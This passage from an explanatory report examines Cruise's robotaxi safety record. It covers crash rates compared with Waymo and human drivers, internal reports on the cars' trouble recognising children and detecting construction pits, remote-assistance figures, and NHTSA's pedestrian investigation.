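|---|---|---|
| Cruise, driverless, all cities (rough estimate) | 6.8 to 8.2 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Waymo, driverless, San Francisco, 2022–2024 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco urban area, 2023 | 2.72 | 1.39 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco alone, 2022 | 5.86 | 3.98 |

The comparison with Waymo is the most reliable because the same researchers applied the same standard to both companies. Cruise's rate in San Francisco was more than four times Waymo's. Most of Waymo's miles there came in 2024, after Cruise had stopped, but Waymo's 2023 rate was also low, at 2.44, based on six crashes.

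The comparison with human drivers is less clear. Cruise's rate of reportable crashes was well above the human rate for the urban area and somewhat above the rate for the city alone. Without the 14 doubtful cases, Cruise's rate would fall to between 4.5 and 5.4, slightly below the city rate. Its injury rate was about half the city rate, but the researchers generally did not count a crash as reportable if someone complained of pain and then left. Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes had no occupants.

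These figures offer little support for Cruise's claim of a large safety advantage, at least for crashes serious enough to report to the police. They also do not show that its cars were worse than San Francisco's drivers.

According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo has since driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, and its research found that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, but its competitors still do not publish comparable mileage, so outside researchers cannot check their crash rates.

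## What internal documents reportedly said about children and holes

Cruise's safety percentages combined every kind of crash. The internal documents that The Intercept described in November 2023 were about two rare and very serious risks, hitting a child and driving into a hole. By then, journalists had been reporting on Cruise's internal safety data for five years.

### Warnings from 2018 to 2022

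In 2018 the technology news site The Information reported on Cruise's tests in San Francisco, drawing on internal data and interviews with people who knew the program. It reported that the safety drivers at the wheel repeatedly had to take over to avoid collisions. The cars swerved, hesitated, sometimes stopped for roadside bushes and had trouble with construction zones.

One incident gave reason to be wary of companies' own crash reports. Cruise told California that a Ford had rear-ended one of its cars, which had stopped to let a pedestrian cross. Someone briefed on the crash said the safety driver had taken over because the car seemed unlikely to yield. A Cruise spokesman said the company was operating with "an abundance of caution".

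In 2019, The Information reported on safety milestones that Cruise had set in 2017. Cruise had calculated that at the end of 2019 its system would be 5% to 11% as safe as a human driver by crash rate, meaning it would crash about 9 to 20 times as often. Another 2019 article in The Information described a demonstration ride for Honda's chief executive, Takahiro Hachigo. The software turned itself off while the car was moving, and the backup driver had to take control. Cruise did not open driverless rides to the public until 2022, so these articles describe much older software.

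In May 2022, someone claiming to work at Cruise wrote to the CPUC, shortly before the commission let the company charge for rides. *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (Stumpf, 2022) recounts the writer's claims that cars regularly got stranded in traffic, that staff could not always move them remotely, and that one internal safety report had waited at least six months to be processed. The writer also said that "employees generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" but were afraid to admit it.

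The CPUC confirmed that it had received the letter and was looking into it. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. The claim about stranded cars was still credible because 911 callers reported dozens of them that year. The passages journalists quoted did not mention children or holes.

### Recognizing children

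The Intercept's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (2023), by Sam Biddle, drew on chat logs, safety assessments and other internal materials. The public knows these materials only through this article, which quotes short passages and gives few dates. In the replies The Intercept printed, Cruise did not dispute that the materials were genuine, but said they might not show everything it had done about a risk.

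The report that Cruise commissioned from Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, did not assess how well the cars recognized children or holes. The lawyers collected about 205,000 documents and may have seen some of the same ones, but they were investigating the October crash and what Cruise told officials about it.

Staff wrote in one of the safety assessments that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children." They worried that a car might go too fast at a crosswalk or near a child who could run into the street. Cruise had no software that could reliably classify small pedestrians as a separate type. It also had little data on children who fell over, rode bicycles, wore costumes or broke away from an adult.

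A Cruise spokesperson, Navideh Forghani, answered that the software had failed only to classify children as children, not to detect them. Detection means registering that something is there, and classification means identifying it. A car that classifies a child as an ordinary pedestrian is still designed to avoid hitting the child, but nothing prompts it to slow down in advance.

A car's speed can determine whether it stops in time. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 times the force of gravity. It needs about 48 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 22 feet from 15 mph. If a child runs out 30 feet ahead, only the faster car hits the child, even though both detected the child at the same moment.

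A Waymo car later hit a child near an elementary school after braking from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo estimated from a computer model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA still opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

In one of Cruise's own tests, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph. That result fits Cruise's distinction between detection and classification, but it is hardly reassuring. After a simulation involving a small child, staff wrote that they could not rule out that a fully autonomous car would have hit the child.

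Other evidence does not fit the distinction. Cruise conceded to The Intercept that in simulations that summer its cars had sometimes temporarily lost track of children at the side of the road, a more basic failure than misjudging what kind of pedestrian they were. Cruise said the problem had occurred only in testing and had been fixed, but did not say how long it had lasted. The Intercept also reported that in some simulations the software missed children more often after Cruise tried to improve it.

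Cruise's internal goal was to be as safe around children as an average Uber driver, but The Intercept reported that the materials showed the company was not meeting it. Erik Moser, Cruise's director of communications, said that in tests before the driverless launch, the cars had beaten a human benchmark in "critical collision avoidance scenarios involving children".

Both statements could be true. Such tests show how well a car brakes or swerves once a child is in danger, but the overall risk also depends on how often the car gets into such situations. The Intercept did not report how far Cruise was from its goal or whether the company later met it.

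Cruise also tried to reduce the risk without fixing the software. Human workers identified children whom the software could not recognize, though The Intercept did not say whether they did this live or from recordings. According to one memo, Cruise ran fewer driverless cars during the day, when more children are out, and judged this effective. The Intercept linked the memo to daytime cuts that Cruise announced in August 2023 without mentioning children. But the California DMV had made Cruise halve its fleet that month, so the risk to children was not the only reason for those cuts.

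### One collision in 300 million miles

Moser told The Intercept that Cruise had assessed the remaining risk that summer and estimated that its fleet could hit a child once every 300 million miles. Moser said the company had since improved on that figure and that no Cruise car had hit a child on the road.

That record says almost nothing about whether the estimate was right. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles. The chance of driving that far without hitting a child would have been high even if the true risk were many times greater than Cruise thought:

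| True rate of collisions with children | Chance of none in 5 million miles |
|---|---|
| One per 300 million miles (Cruise's estimate) | 98% |
| One per 30 million miles | 85% |
| One per 3 million miles | 19% |

With 95% confidence, 5 million miles without a collision rules out only collision rates higher than about one per 1.7 million miles, which is 180 times Cruise's estimate. Confirming the estimate directly would take about 900 million miles without a collision, or 75 years at a million miles a month.

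Cruise must therefore have reached its figure indirectly. Moser said it came from "observed performance on-road", which may mean that Cruise used near misses to estimate how often a collision would follow. That is a reasonable way to study rare events, but it requires many near misses. Cruise's staff had written that the cars met few small pedestrians, which left "very few events to estimate risk from". Without a range of uncertainty, the figure of 300 million miles looks more precise than the data probably justified.

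### Driving into holes

According to The Intercept, Cruise had known for well over a year that its cars could not detect large holes, including construction pits with workers inside. Engineers call holes negative obstacles, and they are hard to detect because nothing rises above the road for the sensors to pick out.

Cruise estimated that, with the fleet it had at the time, one of its cars would drive into an empty pit about once a year, and into a pit with people in it about once every four years. The Intercept also reviewed video in which a Cruise car drove toward a pit with several workers inside, despite the orange cones around it. One worker waved a "SLOW" sign at the windshield. The car stopped abruptly, apparently inches from the workers, and the video did not show whether it had entered the pit.

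Moser replied that Cruise had improved how its cars detected cones, made them avoid construction zones with digging altogether, and had remote staff help immediately. These measures could greatly reduce the danger without teaching the car to recognize a hole. But they depend on the car detecting the cones or having information about the work, and the video shows that cones were not enough at least once.

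Other incidents suggest that the cars had trouble around roadworks. San Francisco agencies reported Cruise cars entering coned-off work zones, and InsideEVs listed a car getting stuck in wet cement among Cruise's 2023 incidents. These incidents do not show how often a car would drive into a pit, so the only figures for that are Cruise's estimates.

The Intercept reported that Cruise was exploring expansion to 11 new cities. If the fleet grew tenfold while the software, the streets and each car's mileage stayed the same, the expected number of accidents would also grow tenfold. The table includes Cruise's estimate for children, assuming the 2023 fleet drove a million miles a month.

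| Event | Expected frequency, 2023 fleet | Expected frequency, ten times the fleet | Chance of at least one in a year, 2023 fleet | Chance of at least one in a year, ten times the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car enters an empty pit | Once a year | 10 a year | 63% | Over 99% |
| Car enters a pit with people inside | Once in 4 years | 2.5 a year | 22% | 92% |
| Car hits a child | Once in 25 years | Once in 2.5 years | 4% | 33% |

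By these figures, a car was about six times as likely to drive into an occupied pit as to hit a child. Better software would lower the expected number of accidents, and Cruise said it had made improvements. But Cruise would have had to cut the risk per mile by 90% to keep yearly accidents from rising while the fleet grew tenfold.

The Intercept also reported that, after a faulty software update, some Cruise cars began making left turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, which they were never supposed to attempt.

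### How often people helped the cars

On 3 November 2023, three days before The Intercept's article, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle (*G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly*, 2023). In the passage Nexa (2023) quoted, two people familiar with the operations said these workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Vogt replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the figure counted how often a car opened a remote assistance session. He said the cars often did so before it was clear they needed help, and solved many of the problems before anyone looked. Other sessions were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed. He said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time overall, and that the 1.5 workers per car probably included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars.

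Cruise told CNBC that remote assistance sessions began every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. These figures are consistent with Vogt's, because if each car needed help 2% to 4% of the time, an assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would be busy 30% to 80% of the time.

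A high number of sessions does not by itself show that the cars were dangerous. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that frequent requests for help were not a safety matter. A car that stops and requests help with a blocked lane is operating cautiously. Robotaxi companies still use remote staff. Waymo had about 70 on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026).

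Remote staff are much less useful when someone runs into the road. Cruise said they answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, but a car at 28 mph travels about 120 feet in that time. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Cruise said the assistants could help identify an object and advise on a route but did not control the car remotely. They could perhaps tell a waiting car that a small figure ahead was a child, but the car would still need software that slowed down for children by itself.

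### The federal pedestrian investigation

NHTSA's investigation into the risk to pedestrians began almost three weeks before The Intercept's article. NHTSA's *PE23018 Open Resume* (2023) lists two crashes that injured pedestrians, including the one on 2 October, and two videos that members of the public had posted online.

In one video, a Cruise car steered toward a person walking a dog before it braked. In the other, a car narrowly missed four pedestrians in a crosswalk, two of them small children. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Cruise said the cars were tracking everyone in both cases and that it had since made changes to give pedestrians more space. If the second car was tracking everyone, it had detected the children and still driven too close to them.

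NHTSA did not know how many such incidents there had been. A shortage of complaints did not show that the cars drove safely, because members of the public could not easily report incidents. The agency's online complaint form required a vehicle identification number, which a pedestrian has no way to find out. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* described emails in which a San Francisco transport official explained this problem.

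Three weeks after The Intercept's article, NHTSA asked Cruise for documents on the cars' ability to identify children, people who had fallen and people in unusual clothing. It also asked, in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), how many of the people and objects in each incident the car had detected and classified correctly throughout. The answers could have tested Cruise's claim that it had a problem only with classification.

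NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 without publishing such a breakdown. Its *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, a broad category that included cases in which someone only perceived a near miss. Five of the incidents were collisions, three of which injured someone, and in all five the car had taken evasive action.

The five collisions give some support to Cruise's claim that its cars were detecting pedestrians. But NHTSA did not say how many of the 1,113 reports involved children. It closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software that made the car pull over after the October crash and no longer had cars operating on public roads. It did not conclude that the cars had been careful enough around children.

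### Known hazards and average safety

Koopman told The Intercept it was a good sign that Cruise was cataloguing and assessing its risks at all. But Koopman thought holes should have been on Cruise's list from the first day, since robotics engineers had known about this hazard for decades. Koopman blamed machine learning companies' habit of considering hazards only after encountering them.

Bryant Walker Smith, an engineer who teaches law at the University of South Carolina, called it "deeply irresponsible" for managers to authorize driverless operation, and tell the public it was reasonably safe, while they had such assessments. Smith was especially struck that Cruise kept operating after a memo indicated that its cars could hit more children than an average ridehail driver would.

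Moser answered that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, will ever have zero risk of collision. Human drivers kill children too, and in an interview Vogt had become emotional about a four-year-old girl whom a driver killed in San Francisco. Lee argued that delay could also lead to deaths.

That argument is strong if the cars are safer overall, but Cruise's average crash rate could not show whether they were safe around children. Its published record implied about three serious crashes per million miles, or 900 in 300 million miles. Cruise estimated that its cars would hit a child once in that distance. If they hit children ten times instead, the total would rise by only nine crashes, or 1%.

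Koopman argued that Cruise should have kept developing the cars with safety drivers aboard for as long as it knew about the problem with children, and said that companies remove safety drivers "for publicity and optics and investor confidence". Smith found it hard to defend imposing an increased risk on other people without a safety driver as backup.

Safety drivers cost money and can make mistakes. Cruise had reduced the risk in other ways, such as avoiding certain areas and running fewer cars by day, but it did not tell The Intercept how much these measures had lowered the chance of hitting a child. Koopman doubted that Cruise could be sure its cars were avoiding children they could not always recognize.
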